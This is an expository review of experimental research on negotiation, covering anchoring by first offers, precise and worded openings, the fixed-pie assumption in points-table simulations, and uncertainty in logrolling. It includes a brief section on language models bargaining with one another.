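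Orr and Guthrie report that paying people for accuracy has mostly failed to reduce anchoring, though it should help if the cause is that people stop adjusting early to save effort. They add that anchoring also occurs in tasks where people have no need to adjust.

The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler tested whether an anchor affects the content of people's thoughts. They asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller or shorter than 150 metres, then had some estimate its height and others its width. The anchor shifted estimates of height much more than estimates of width. If the number had merely stuck in people's minds, it should have shifted both about equally.

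Strack and Mussweiler's alternative is selective accessibility. A person who hears a number briefly considers whether it could be right by looking for facts that would support it. Even if the person then rejects the number, those facts are still fresh in memory and dominate the next estimate. In their example, somebody asked whether the Mississippi is more than 3,000 miles long pictures the whole river from the Canadian border to the Gulf of Mexico before deciding that it is not. Somebody asked whether it is between 1,000 and 1,500 miles long can reject the range without picturing the whole river. The first person will give the higher estimate.

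The theory predicts that a high price makes buyers think of an item's good points. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Galinsky uses it to explain the estate agents' valuations. A high listing price, he argues, drew their attention to features such as spacious rooms or a new roof, and away from a small yard or an old furnace. Mechanics given a low figure for a car similarly focused on its worn belts and failing clutch rather than its low mileage.

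A third theory, scale distortion, holds that an anchor can change the number a person gives without changing what the person believes about the item. *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* describes how people who had first estimated the calories in a strawberry gave a lower calorie estimate for a medium portion of French fries than people who had first estimated the calories in a pizza. According to the theory, both groups may have had the same impression of the fries. But 300 calories seems like a lot after thinking about a strawberry, so the first group needed a smaller number to express that impression.

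A price of $50 for a bicycle may sound modest to a buyer who has just heard $58 and steep to one who has just heard $42. The opening offer can change the dollar figure that seems fair without changing the buyer's opinion of the bicycle. *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* extends this idea to alternatives, proposing that a negotiator with several alternatives will underestimate the bargaining zone more than a negotiator with one, because each alternative is another anchor. On this view, having more alternatives could make a seller ask for less.

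These three theories would apply equally to a number on a wheel. But a first offer comes from someone who wants something, and an extreme one may make that person seem powerful, so that the recipient concedes more. Oesch and Galinsky cite evidence that better alternatives raise negotiators' aspirations and that higher aspirations lead to more extreme first offers, so an extreme offer may be a real, though unreliable, sign of power.

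### Four openings from a scripted seller

Few experimenters had measured any of these mechanisms directly. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined a meta-analysis with two large experiments that measured eight mechanisms at once. They preregistered both experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. All the participants were in the United States and played the buyer.

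In the first experiment, 1,052 people read the pharmaceutical plant case and learned that they could pay at most $25 million. The seller then opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people negotiated to buy a café. The deal involved several issues and allowed trades that would help both sides, and buyers needed at least 6,300 points. The seller again opened at one of four levels of ambition.

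Buyers first estimated the chance of an impasse and answered four questions about the relationship, such as whether the offer was a good foundation for dealing with this seller in future. Petrowsky and colleagues used these answers to measure subjective value, which more generally means a negotiator's satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship. Buyers then made a counteroffer. The scripted seller rejected anything below its opening demand and asked for more. The exchange ended when the buyer met that demand or had made four counteroffers.

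In both experiments, more ambitious openings led to higher counteroffers, a greater expected risk of impasse and lower subjective value. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure the four opening levels accounted for.

| Buyer's response | Plant: one issue | Café: several issues |
|---|---|---|
| First counteroffer | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Final counteroffer | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| Expected chance of a deal | 20.8% | 14.9% |
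| Subjective value | 24.5% | 19.9% |

In the plant case, each $5 million step in the opening raised the first counteroffer by about 0.32 standard deviations and the final one by 0.50. It also lowered the expected chance of a deal by 0.40 standard deviations and subjective value by 0.43. In the café case, a step up raised the first counteroffer by 0.22 and the final one by 0.38, and lowered the expected chance of a deal by 0.34 and subjective value by 0.39.

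Petrowsky and colleagues predicted that all the effects would be weaker in the more complex negotiation. The difference was statistically significant for the counteroffers but not for the expected chance of a deal or for subjective value. For the first counteroffer, it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.028). The two cases also differ in subject, stakes and scoring, so the number and type of issues may not fully explain the difference.

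The first counteroffer is probably the best measure of the opening offer's influence, because the script itself affects the final one. If the seller asks for $21 million, a buyer willing to pay $24 million has no reason to bid more than $21 million, and the exchange ends as soon as the bid reaches that amount. If the seller asks for $36 million, the same buyer hears three refusals and may raise the bid to $24 million. Some of the gap between the two final counteroffers would therefore appear even if the opening offer had no lasting effect on the buyer's judgement.

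Three of the four openings in the plant case were also above the buyer's $25 million limit. Since the seller never made a concession, buyers who kept to their limit could reach a deal only if the seller had opened at $21 million. When buyers estimated the risk of impasse, they did not know that the seller would never concede, but they could see that a $36 million demand was $11 million more than they could pay. They may therefore have been pessimistic because of this gap as well as because the demand offended them.

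Because the seller never compromised, the experiments produced no negotiated prices, so Petrowsky and colleagues used the final counteroffer instead. In an ordinary negotiation, the person who makes the opening offer can make concessions, and this could reverse the effect on the chance of a deal. In another experiment that Orr and Guthrie recount, Russell Korobkin and Guthrie asked students to imagine a dispute over a defective car. The seller's final settlement offer was always $12,000, but it followed an opening offer of either $2,000 or $10,000. Students were more likely to accept the $12,000 after the $2,000 opening, because they had come to expect little and the final offer looked generous.

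Oesch and Galinsky's review describes similar findings. In early experiments on price bargaining, the most successful strategy was to open at an extreme and then make moderate concessions. A 2002 experiment by Oesch and Glen Whyte found that the best openings lay outside the bargaining zone, but not so far outside that the recipient dismissed them. The plant case shows how people respond to an ambitious demand, but its seller does not yield, so it can't show what such a demand earns a seller who is willing to bargain.

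### What the buyers said they were thinking

After their last counteroffer, the buyers in Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments rated three statements for each mechanism. One statement for selective accessibility was that the first offer had made them think of the plant's "upsides and benefits", and one for insufficient adjustment was that it had felt wrong to move further from the seller's offer. Other statements covered the seller's power and unpleasantness, the buyer's anger and financial limits, and whether the seller could have asked for more. Buyers of the café also rated how much the offer had revealed about the seller's priorities.

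A mechanism can explain why higher openings produce higher counteroffers only if higher openings increase it and people who report more of it make higher counteroffers. Both of the classic anchoring mechanisms met only the second condition. Buyers who reported more thoughts of the plant's benefits, or more reluctance to move away from the offer, bid more, but higher openings led buyers to report fewer such thoughts and less reluctance.

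Suppose a higher opening offer reduces thoughts about the benefits by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of such thoughts raises the counteroffer by 0.3. Through this route, the higher opening would lower the counteroffer by 0.06, so something else must account for the rise in counteroffers. The claim in the paper's abstract that selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers is misleading, because the results in the body run in the opposite direction.

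Petrowsky and colleagues expected three mechanisms to help the opener, but only power worked as predicted. Higher openings made the seller seem more powerful, and buyers who saw the seller as powerful made higher counteroffers. Anger and unpleasantness mattered more for the harm that high openings did. The mechanisms together explained some of the variation in the expected chance of a deal, and anger accounted for 42% of that explained variation in the plant case and 52% in the café case.

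In the same analysis, insufficient adjustment had a large share for first counteroffers, 33% in the plant case and 65% in the café case. These shares do not support the classic explanation, because they measure how closely a mechanism is associated with the counteroffers, regardless of whether the opening offer increased or decreased that mechanism.

Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that buyers judged their adjustment by its absolute size. For example, a buyer might answer a $26 million demand with $19 million and a $36 million demand with $21 million. The second offer is $15 million below the demand, compared with $7 million for the first, so it may well feel like a more than sufficient adjustment, even though the buyer has moved toward the anchor by bidding $2 million more.

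The researchers suggest that anger interfered with selective accessibility, since a buyer who has just heard an outrageous price may be too annoyed with the seller to think about the plant's merits. They also considered whether people lack access to such processes, which might make the questionnaire useless, but they argue that this should have produced no relationship rather than a reversed one. Both scales had responded in the expected direction in separate validation studies of 220 people each.

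Petrowsky and colleagues offer plausible explanations but call them speculation, and the order of events allows others. Buyers answered these questions after the counteroffers, when many had heard the seller refuse repeatedly, so their perceptions of power may have come from those refusals rather than the opening number. Buyers who had bid high may also have told themselves afterwards that the seller was strong. The researchers put the questions last to avoid influencing the bids, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot show that the perceptions came first.

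These results weaken the case for using selective accessibility to explain the effect of first offers, at least offers far beyond what the recipient can pay. They do not refute it as an explanation of anchoring in general, since anchoring also occurs with questions that provoke no anger, such as one about the Mississippi. If perceived power explains the effect of first offers, some of the apparent anchoring is an inference about the other side, and a buyer could be right to make it.

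### Precise numbers and different wording

People may respond differently to an opening of $58.37 than to one of $58, even though the prices are almost the same. One explanation is that a precise figure makes people think in smaller units. A buyer who hears $60 might work down from it in steps of $5, while a buyer who hears $58.37 might use steps of 50 cents and stop closer to the opening price. Another explanation is that a precise figure makes the seller look well informed.

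Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, separated these explanations by comparing amateurs with experts. Their five experiments, with 1,320 people, covered negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. For amateurs, the anchoring effect of the opening offer grew steadily as the offer became more precise. For experts, the relationship was an inverted U, in which some precision helped the person making the offer but too much backfired.

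The experts' opinion of the sender explains the downturn better than smaller mental units do, because smaller units should keep making the offer more effective as it becomes more precise. The experts took excessive precision as a sign of incompetence, and the penalty disappeared when the sender gave reasons that made the choice of figure look competent. Amateurs tended to see precision as a sign of confidence and competence, according to Program on Negotiation's *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account*. It advises rounding up when facing an expert unless there is a good explanation for the exact figure.

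The turning point therefore depends on what the recipient knows about prices in that trade and whether the sender can justify the figure, not on a fixed number of digits. An estate agent who sees a house priced to the last dollar may wonder what calculation could support it, while a first-time buyer may assume there was one.

An opening proposal's effect can depend on its wording as well as its number. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* reports five experiments comparing offers, such as "I am offering this bicycle for $58", with requests, such as "I am requesting $58 for this bicycle". Opening offers gave the first mover the usual advantage. Opening requests drew recipients' attention to what they would have to give up, which made them more reluctant to concede and eliminated or reversed the advantage.

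### When going first hurts

A first offer can also anchor the negotiation at a price that hurts the person who made it. Suppose the bicycle seller underestimates the buyer's interest and opens at $48, when the buyer was about to offer $52. The seller has lost at least $4 by speaking first. Petrowsky and colleagues call this mis-anchoring, and *When your anchor sinks your boat* links such disadvantages to unequal information between the two sides, even when price is the only issue. In a Columbia Business School article, Galinsky therefore advises negotiators to find out an item's market value, and what it is worth to the other side and to themselves, before making the first offer. One of his experiments on the problem used a 1970 Ford Thunderbird. A used car's published value gives a seller only part of that information, since it does not show what a particular buyer would pay.

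In a negotiation over several issues, an opening offer can reveal what the first mover wants as well as a willingness to accept a low price. David Loschelder and colleagues showed in experiments published in 2014 and 2016 that first movers can lose out by revealing this, particularly on a compatible issue, where both sides want the same outcome. Petrowsky and colleagues summarise one of their examples, in which a job candidate and a recruiter both want the candidate to work in a certain city.

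Suppose this city is worth 40 points to each of them, and they also have 100 points of salary to divide. If they agree on the city at once and split the salary equally, each gets 90 points. But if the candidate opens by asking for the city, the recruiter can pretend to prefer another one and "concede" the city in return for 70 of the salary points. The recruiter then gets 110 points and the candidate gets 70. The total is still 180, so the agreement is just as efficient, but the candidate has given up 20 points to get a city the recruiter wanted anyway.

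A recruiter's feigned reluctance about the city works only if the candidate believes the conflict is real. A candidate who starts from the fixed-pie assumption is easy to fool because they already expect the recruiter to be reluctant. Making the first offer may still help the candidate on salary through anchoring, so whether moving first helps overall depends on which effect is larger. Petrowsky and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found no first-mover disadvantage on average in complex negotiations, though some individual experiments had found one.

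Their café experiment did not test this danger, because all four openings revealed about the same amount about the seller's priorities and were designed to differ only in how ambitious they were. It found that a more demanding offer draws higher counteroffers when the information in it is held constant. A real negotiator has to decide both how ambitious to make an opening and how much to reveal in it.

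### Bargaining between language models

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. A seller scored 0 for selling at a notional minimum price and 1 for selling at its target. The instruction raised the seller's average score from 0.61 to 0.98 when GPT-4o played both sides, and from 0.15 to 0.78 when Llama 3 did. Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced these scores only to 0.92 and 0.59. Buyers that reasoned at length before replying were less susceptible.

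The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Takenami and colleagues used the minimum and maximum prices only for scoring and didn't give them to the models, so the buyers had a target but no firm limit, unlike the human buyers in the plant case. With GPT-4o, the average buyer facing an anchoring seller paid more than its notional maximum. The simulations can help researchers test a design cheaply before recruiting people, but they are not independent evidence about human psychology. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce the pattern of human haggling without sharing its causes.

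## Simulated negotiations over several issues

When parties negotiate only a price, they have no other issue to trade against it, so experimenters can't measure how much they lose by assuming a fixed pie. To measure that loss, experimenters set up integrative negotiations and assign preferences to the parties.

### A job offer in points

Each participant takes a role and receives a table showing how many points every possible outcome is worth to that role. Each aims to earn as many points as possible. Participants can talk freely but cannot see each other's tables. The experimenter has both tables, and can therefore calculate the largest possible joint gain and compare it with what each pair achieves.

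The slides for MIT's *New Recruit Negotiations* (2005) include the tables for a classroom exercise of this kind, in which a recruiter and a job candidate have eight issues to settle. These are the points for three of them:

| Issue | Outcome | Recruiter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | 30 days | 0 | 1,600 |
| | 25 days | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| | 20 days | 2,000 | 800 |
| | 15 days | 3,000 | 400 |
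| | 10 days | 4,000 | 0 |
| Moving expenses repaid | 100% | 0 | 3,200 |
| | 90% | 200 | 2,400 |
| | 80% | 400 | 1,600 |
| | 70% | 600 | 800 |
| | 60% | 800 | 0 |
| Company car | LUX EX2 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| | MOD 250 | 900 | 900 |
| | RAND XTR | 600 | 600 |
| | DE PAS 450 | 300 | 300 |
| | PALO LSR | 0 | 0 |

The two sides want opposite things on vacation and moving expenses, but the recruiter cares more about vacation and the candidate more about moving expenses. If they meet in the middle on both, each gets 2,400 points. If the recruiter gets the 10-day vacation and the candidate gets full moving expenses, the recruiter has 4,000 points and the candidate 3,200. The car is a compatible issue, since both want the LUX EX2.

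The exercise also includes a signing bonus, on which the recruiter loses 1,000 points for every 1,000 the candidate gains. A participant who assumes a fixed pie is therefore right about part of the negotiation, but has to find out where the assumption holds.

### Guessing the other side's table

Researchers cannot tell from a low joint total what negotiators believed, because negotiators may hide their priorities out of caution. They therefore measure beliefs directly, often by asking participants to fill in a blank copy of the other side's table. They can do this before the talks, during a pause and after the deal. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) combined numerical estimates with rating scales and participants' remarks while thinking aloud. All three kinds of evidence pointed to a fixed-pie assumption at the start.

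A candidate who fully held this assumption would fill in the recruiter's table by reversing the order of the points in their own. They would guess that the recruiter gets 1,600 points for 10 days of vacation, 3,200 for repaying only 60% of the moving expenses and 1,200 for the PALO LSR. These guesses contain two different mistakes, which researchers score separately.

Researchers call a mistake about the other side's priorities a fixed-sum error. A simple score adds up the distances between the guesses and the true values. Here the candidate is 2,400 points too low on vacation and 2,400 too high on moving expenses, for an error of 4,800. Another candidate might guess 3,000 for vacation and 1,500 for moving expenses, for an error of 1,700, and still know enough to propose the trade.

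A negotiator makes an incompatibility error by believing that the other side wants the opposite of what they want, when both want the same thing. The candidate makes this error by assuming that the recruiter would like the PALO LSR best. A candidate who thinks the recruiter would get 500 points from the LUX EX2 and none from the PALO LSR does not make it, because they are wrong about the number of points but right about which one the recruiter prefers.

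Estimates of the other side's priorities made before the talks may not reflect a firm belief in a fixed pie. Participants who must fill in a blank table without any information can simply reverse their own numbers, and some may have very little confidence in the guess. The question may also prompt them to think about the other side's priorities when they otherwise would not have. Asking participants to think aloud avoids that prompt, but people can rely on an assumption without voicing it.

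Asking negotiators how many points the other side earned in total is a poor way to test whether they noticed a possible trade between issues. Suppose a candidate settles on the midpoint for both vacation and moving expenses, and believes the recruiter's points table is the reverse of their own. The candidate will estimate that the recruiter got 800 points from vacation and 1,600 from moving expenses, when the true figures are 2,000 and 400. Both pairs add up to 2,400, so the candidate's estimate of the total is correct even though the candidate missed the trade.

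### Learning in the first few minutes

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies comparing what negotiators believed about each other with what they earned. Most at first expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many then learned that joint gains were possible, mostly within the first few minutes of talking. Negotiators who understood the other side's interests did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

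According to the companion chapter, negotiators' beliefs before the talks were unrelated to their results, but beliefs that emerged during the first five minutes predicted both individual and joint profit. Thompson and Hastie conclude that a novice who arrives with the wrong idea need not do badly, as long as they correct it during the talks.

However, the missing relationship may partly reflect how common the initial belief was. If 90 of 100 negotiators start with the same assumption, their starting beliefs can explain little of the difference between good deals and bad ones. The assumption could still be leading all 90 to worse agreements than they would otherwise reach. To find out, an experimenter would have to give some negotiators a different belief at the start and see whether they reached better agreements.

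The relationship at five minutes also has more than one possible explanation. Accuracy may well improve the deal, because a candidate who knows that the recruiter cares mainly about vacation can propose the efficient trade. But a frank recruiter could produce the same pattern by telling the candidate about vacation early on and being open to trades later. Accurate beliefs would then be partly a sign that the talks were already going well.

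Timing probably matters because negotiators make commitments as they go. A candidate who learns the recruiter's priorities before discussing vacation can offer to take 10 days in return for full moving expenses. If the candidate has already agreed to 20 days, they have to persuade the recruiter to reopen that issue, and the recruiter may suspect a trick.

Thompson and Hastie also found that the fixed-sum and incompatibility errors appeared to be unrelated. One plausible reason is that different evidence corrects them. A candidate who hears that the recruiter cares more about vacation than about moving expenses still does not know which car the recruiter prefers. A pair could also discover at once that they want the same car, yet still split every other issue evenly. In simulations with only one or two compatible issues, the measure of who is prone to incompatibility errors may also be too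 rough to show a relationship.

### Repeated deals in a market

Most simulations end after one agreement, but in *Integrative bargaining in a competitive market* (Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale, 1983), buyers and sellers negotiated with as many partners as they could in a fixed period. The experiment appeared in a journal in 1985. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) describes the task as a wholesale trade in refrigerators. Company policy fixed the price, so traders bargained over expenses such as shipping and financing terms.

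As traders gained experience, they struck more integrative deals, so whatever they assumed at the beginning did not keep them in poor agreements permanently. The market also moved toward a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no trader could do better by changing only their own behaviour. This is different from Nash's bargaining solution.

Traders could have improved without giving up the fixed-pie assumption, though. Some may have learned what their partners wanted, but others may only have noticed which packages people accepted. Competition could also have improved their agreements. In the job example, a recruiter who offers every candidate 20 days of vacation and 80% of moving expenses will lose them to a rival who offers 10 days and 100%, because candidates get 3,200 points instead of 2,400. The recruiter can copy the rival's package without understanding why candidates like it.

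A second result fits this reading. According to Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale, traders who had to reach a moderately difficult profit level to complete a deal made more profitable deals than traders with no such minimum. If the recruiter and the candidate each needed at least 3,000 points from vacation and moving expenses, the double compromise would give them too few, and they would have to keep looking even though the requirement gives neither of them any information about the other.

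The market experiment also showed that the wording of a task can change settlements even when the payoffs are the same. In Neale and Bazerman's illustration, a wholesaler makes an $8,000 sale and the buyer wants $2,000 of expenses covered. The wholesaler can try to cut the expenses from $2,000 or to raise the net profit from $6,000, which amounts to the same thing. Traders whose instructions referred to profit conceded more and completed more deals, which gave them a higher total profit. Traders whose instructions referred to expenses made more on each deal.

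### Missing what both sides want

Negotiators are least reliable at learning the other side's preferences on issues where both sides want the same thing, though these ought to be the easiest. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number of negotiators never realised that they agreed on such an issue, and settled for something worse. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes an eight-issue simulation by Leigh Thompson in which the parties had identical preferences on two issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of the two.

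Since 39% of pairs missed the best outcome on at least one of the two compatible issues, the failure rate per issue was between 19.5%, if no pair missed both, and 39%, if every pair that missed one also missed the other. Pairs therefore found the shared best outcome on between 61% and about 80% of these issues. The failures are still striking, because a negotiator who asked for their own best outcome on these issues would also have been asking for what the other side wanted.

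In Bazerman's example, a company wants to train its employees so that it can use them more flexibly, and the employees want training because it would make their jobs more secure. An employee who assumes that management will resist may ask for less training than both sides want, and management may agree. In the recruiter and candidate exercise, the two would each lose 600 points by settling on the RAND XTR in this way.

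Bazerman reports that even negotiators who reached the best outcome for both sides commonly thought they had "beat" the other side on the issue. Researchers who looked only at points would miss this large error, because the settlement was as good as it could be. The mistaken belief may do harm later by making negotiators overconfident about their ability to persuade.

### Assuming that others have the same priorities

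Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, argue that people start by assuming the other side's payoff table mirrors their own because of the process behind false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's views. The candidate cares twice as much about moving expenses as about vacation and, without better evidence, expects the recruiter to do the same. The candidate also knows that employers like to pay less and grant less time off, and so assumes that the two sides have the same priorities but want opposite outcomes, which makes the negotiation look like a fixed pie.

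De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, describes the habit more generally, saying that negotiators facing complex and uncertain information fill in the gaps from their own perspective. A person who knows nothing about a stranger's tastes can reasonably treat their own as some evidence of what people like. That evidence is weaker here, because the recruiter has a different job to do and will not be paying for a moving van.

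Projection explains fixed-sum errors much better than it explains incompatibility errors. A candidate who wanted the LUX EX2 and projected that preference onto the recruiter would correctly expect the recruiter to want it too. To get the car wrong, the candidate has to assume that their preferences are opposed. If people make the two errors for different reasons, that would help explain why Thompson and Hastie found no relationship between them.

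### Missing information and misused information

A false belief at the start of a negotiation leads to a bad deal only if it goes uncorrected. The parties may never exchange the information that would correct it, or they may exchange it and misread it. In the exercise, the candidate may never ask how the recruiter feels about vacation. Or the recruiter may say that long vacations are a serious problem, and the candidate may dismiss this as a bargaining ploy. *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode* (Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft, 1995) reports two experiments in which fixed-pie expectations led to poorer agreements in both ways.

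The difference matters in practice because getting people to talk more should help if the problem is missing information, but may do little for a candidate who treats every statement as a bluff. The candidate's suspicion is sometimes justified, as the analysis of cheap talk showed. To call that suspicion a processing error, a researcher has to show that the statement was good evidence and that the candidate gave it too little weight.

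Thompson's *They saw a negotiation* compared people who had access to the same conversation. In its first experiment, observers who supported neither side were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests, so the conversation evidently contained clues to them. This comparison alone does not show that taking sides distorts judgement, because negotiators, unlike observers, must plan what to say next while they listen.

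Its second experiment addresses that objection by comparing partisan observers with neutral ones. Greater involvement made the partisan observers less accurate and the neutral observers more accurate. None of them was negotiating, so the burden of arguing a case cannot explain the difference. Paying closer attention seems to help people who have no side to defend and hurt people who do. A third experiment found the same result.

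### How a wrong guess can confirm itself

Sometimes a negotiator's own behavior keeps correcting information out of the talks. Richard Larrick and George Wu demonstrated this in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, three studies of distributive negotiations. Negotiators consistently underestimated the bargaining zone and therefore overestimated the share of the surplus they had won.

Larrick and Wu propose an explanation, asymmetric disconfirmation, that works even if nobody starts with a biased guess. For example, many bicycle sellers might each accept no less than $40 and face buyers who will pay up to $60. Half the sellers guess that the buyer's limit is $50 and half guess $70, so they are right on average. A seller who guesses $70 asks for $65, meets a firm refusal and lowers the estimate to about $60. A seller who guesses $50 asks for $48, and the buyer accepts without giving any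 sign that they would have paid more.

After the talks, half the sellers still believe the buyer's limit was $50, and half now believe it was $60. Their average estimate has fallen to $55, so the zone seems $15 wide on average instead of $20. A seller who sold for $48 and still believes the limit was $50 thinks they won $8 of a $10 surplus, when the surplus was $20.

This can affect the price, since a seller who asks for $48 will not get $58. But buyers can make the matching mistake of overestimating the seller's limit and offer more than they need to. If both sides err equally, the effects on the average price may largely cancel out, with each side convinced that it got the better of the other.

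The fixed-pie assumption could persist because negotiators who wrongly expect opposition get less feedback than those who wrongly expect room to trade. Larrick and Wu described the same asymmetry, although they studied negotiations in which the pie really was fixed. If a candidate and a recruiter both expect opposition on every issue, the candidate proposes midpoints and the recruiter accepts them. Each leaves with 2,400 points from vacation and moving expenses, roughly what they thought they could get. Someone who suspects that priorities differ will propose a trade and learn from the reply whether they do.

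According to *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, negotiators also attribute bargaining behaviour mainly to personality, even though it depends heavily on the person's situation. They often know too little about that situation to take it into account. A recruiter with several strong applicants has good reason to hold firm, but the candidate may conclude that the recruiter is disagreeable. If the candidate is then guarded at their next meeting, the recruiter may respond in kind and seem to confirm the candidate's judgment.

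### Three parties instead of two

If people expect conflict because they picture two opponents, adding a third party might weaken that expectation. Weingart, Kern and colleagues (2020) found this effect in three studies, reported in *The 'fixed' pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*. According to Montgomery (2020), in *Research*, a summary published by Carnegie Mellon University, the first study compared face-to-face negotiations between two people with those among three. The researchers measured fixed-pie beliefs after participants had prepared but before they began to talk. People about to negotiate in a group of three held weaker fixed-pie beliefs and later used more integrative tactics. Two further studies checked that cues in the original materials had not produced the difference in beliefs.

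Negotiators have a sensible reason to expect less conflict in a larger group. When an issue has only two possible outcomes, at least two of any three people must want the same one. A participant who expects to find an ally on some issues may therefore be reasoning well.

The groups of three and the pairs reached equally efficient agreements. Weingart and colleagues argue that the groups used better tactics, partly because of weaker fixed-pie beliefs, and that these tactics made up for the greater complexity of negotiating with more people. This is plausible because three sets of preferences are harder to reconcile than two, but the results would also be equal if neither the beliefs nor the extra complexity made much difference. The differences in beliefs and tactics are clearer than any effect of those beliefs on the final agreement.

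### When the points are uncertain

The recruiter's table assigns exactly 4,000 points to a 10-day vacation policy, but real employers can only estimate what such a policy will be worth. In *Playing it safe*, Schauer, Majer and colleagues (2026) screened 6,608 articles and re-examined 581 experiments on integrative negotiation, and found only four studies on how uncertain outcomes affect logrolling. None directly compared negotiators facing certain outcomes with those facing uncertain ones.

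They then ran three preregistered experiments with 253 pairs, mostly students. Each pair negotiated eight issues, such as how to divide farming regions between two companies or public funds between two states. An uncertain outcome offered points with a stated probability. The researchers matched the expected value (points multiplied by probability) of certain and uncertain outcomes, so 80 certain points corresponded to about 114 points with a probability of 70%.

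In the table below, 0% means that pairs did no better than if they had split every issue evenly, and 100% means that they made every worthwhile trade. The percentages are calculated from the average joint totals that Schauer and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Condition | Share of the possible gain from trading |
|---|---|---|
| First (32 pairs) | Most important issues certain | 70% |
| | Most important issues uncertain | 7% |
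| Second (123 pairs) | Issues certain for both sides | 52% |
| | Issues uncertain for both sides | 42% |
| Third (98 pairs) | All outcomes certain | 52% |
| | Uncertain, with equal probabilities | 37% |
| | Uncertain, with varying probabilities | 23% |

The very large gap in the first experiment is misleading because it combines a helpful effect of caution with a harmful one. When a party's most important issues had certain payoffs, its less important ones were uncertain. Two negotiators who only wanted to avoid risk would then have given way on the uncertain issues and reached the efficient trade by accident. When the most important issues were uncertain, the same caution worked against the trade. The second experiment avoided this by making each issue either certain for both sides or uncertain for both, and the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points.

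In the second experiment, negotiators were already cautious in the first proposals they wrote down, before any discussion. Between them, the members of a pair gave up an average of 9.6 steps on the uncertain issues and 5.7 on the certain ones. Schauer and colleagues believe that these early concessions largely account for the lower joint totals, but their estimate of that indirect effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pairs facing odds of 50% or better traded about as well as pairs facing worse odds, with no detectable difference between them.

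It is less clear that these negotiators made a mistake. Schauer and colleagues give an example with two issues in which splitting both gives a party 24 + 12 = 36 points and logrolling gives 40 + 4 = 44. If all the points are doubled and each issue has an independent 50% chance of yielding its points, the expected values are still 36 and 44. But logrolling now puts 80 of the party's 88 possible points on one issue, so the party ends up with 8 points or fewer half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under the split. A cautious person who fully understood both sides' priorities could still choose the split.

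This defence is weaker for the third experiment's condition with varying probabilities. In that condition, the outcome a party liked best on an issue was also the most likely to yield points, so conceding reduced the party's chance of scoring as well as its expected points. Negotiators seemed to steer each other away from the least likely outcomes, even on issues that mattered little to them. But the difference between the two uncertain conditions was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that attention to risk was the cause. Another possible explanation is that extra numbers make a table harder to understand.

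These results complicate the evidence about the fixed-pie assumption, because low joint totals can come from caution or confusion as well as from a false belief about the other side. In the video recordings of the first experiment, pairs talked more often about the importance of issues whose outcomes were certain, but only information about the uncertain issues predicted higher joint totals. The pairs neglected the most helpful information, whatever they assumed about each other's interests.

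### What a points table leaves out

In all these simulations, the experimenter built in opportunities for joint gain, so the results can show how people respond to such opportunities but not how often they arise. Bazerman writes that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely distributive. That may be true, since most deals involve delivery dates, payment terms or future business, but it needs evidence from outside the laboratory. If most of the issues left to settle in real negotiations are genuine conflicts, people who start with the fixed-pie assumption will lose less by it than the simulations suggest.

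A points table also spares negotiators some of the hardest work, which is deciding how much each issue matters to them. The candidate in the simulation knows that full moving expenses are worth exactly twice as much as a 30-day vacation. A real candidate may not have thought about it, and cannot explain priorities they have not yet worked out. Simulations probably make good trades easier to find in this respect, but they also make them harder to find by removing what people in the same field know about each other. An experienced recruiter, for example, already has a fair idea of what candidates with young children care about.

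Joint totals also need care because they treat a point for the recruiter as equal to a point for the candidate. This is harmless in a game, but in a real negotiation there is no obvious way to equate one side's gain in money with the other's gain in free time. Joint totals also leave out anything not listed in the payoff table. If a candidate concedes vacation days to start a new job on good terms, the candidate loses points and the experimenter records a poor result.

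The participants are another limitation. Thompson (1990), in *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, reviewed the experimental evidence and found that biased judgements were associated with inefficient agreements, while personality seemed to matter little. She suggested that personality might have seemed unimportant because the participants resembled one another and the tasks left them little room to behave differently. The same restrictions could affect findings about beliefs. Students who play a role for an hour also have no union members to answer to and will probably never negotiate with each other again.

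Participants in a simulated negotiation can only choose among the outcomes in the points table. Follett's two library readers settled their dispute over a window by opening another one in the next room. An experimenter who turned that dispute into a points table would probably have listed several positions for the original window and left out the best solution.

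## Experiments that change who made the proposal

Researchers have mostly studied reactive devaluation using public disputes rather than points tables. They showed all participants the same proposal and varied only who was said to have written it. Because people can disagree about what such a proposal is worth, the effect is easier to find but harder to distinguish from a reasonable inference based on its source.

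### An arms plan with three possible authors

In 1986 the psychologist Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians about a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range nuclear weapons, then eliminate all their nuclear weapons over about 15 years. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed it. The researchers told some people this, told others that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, and told the rest that it came from a group of strategy analysts. They analysed only the answers of people who said the plan was new to them.

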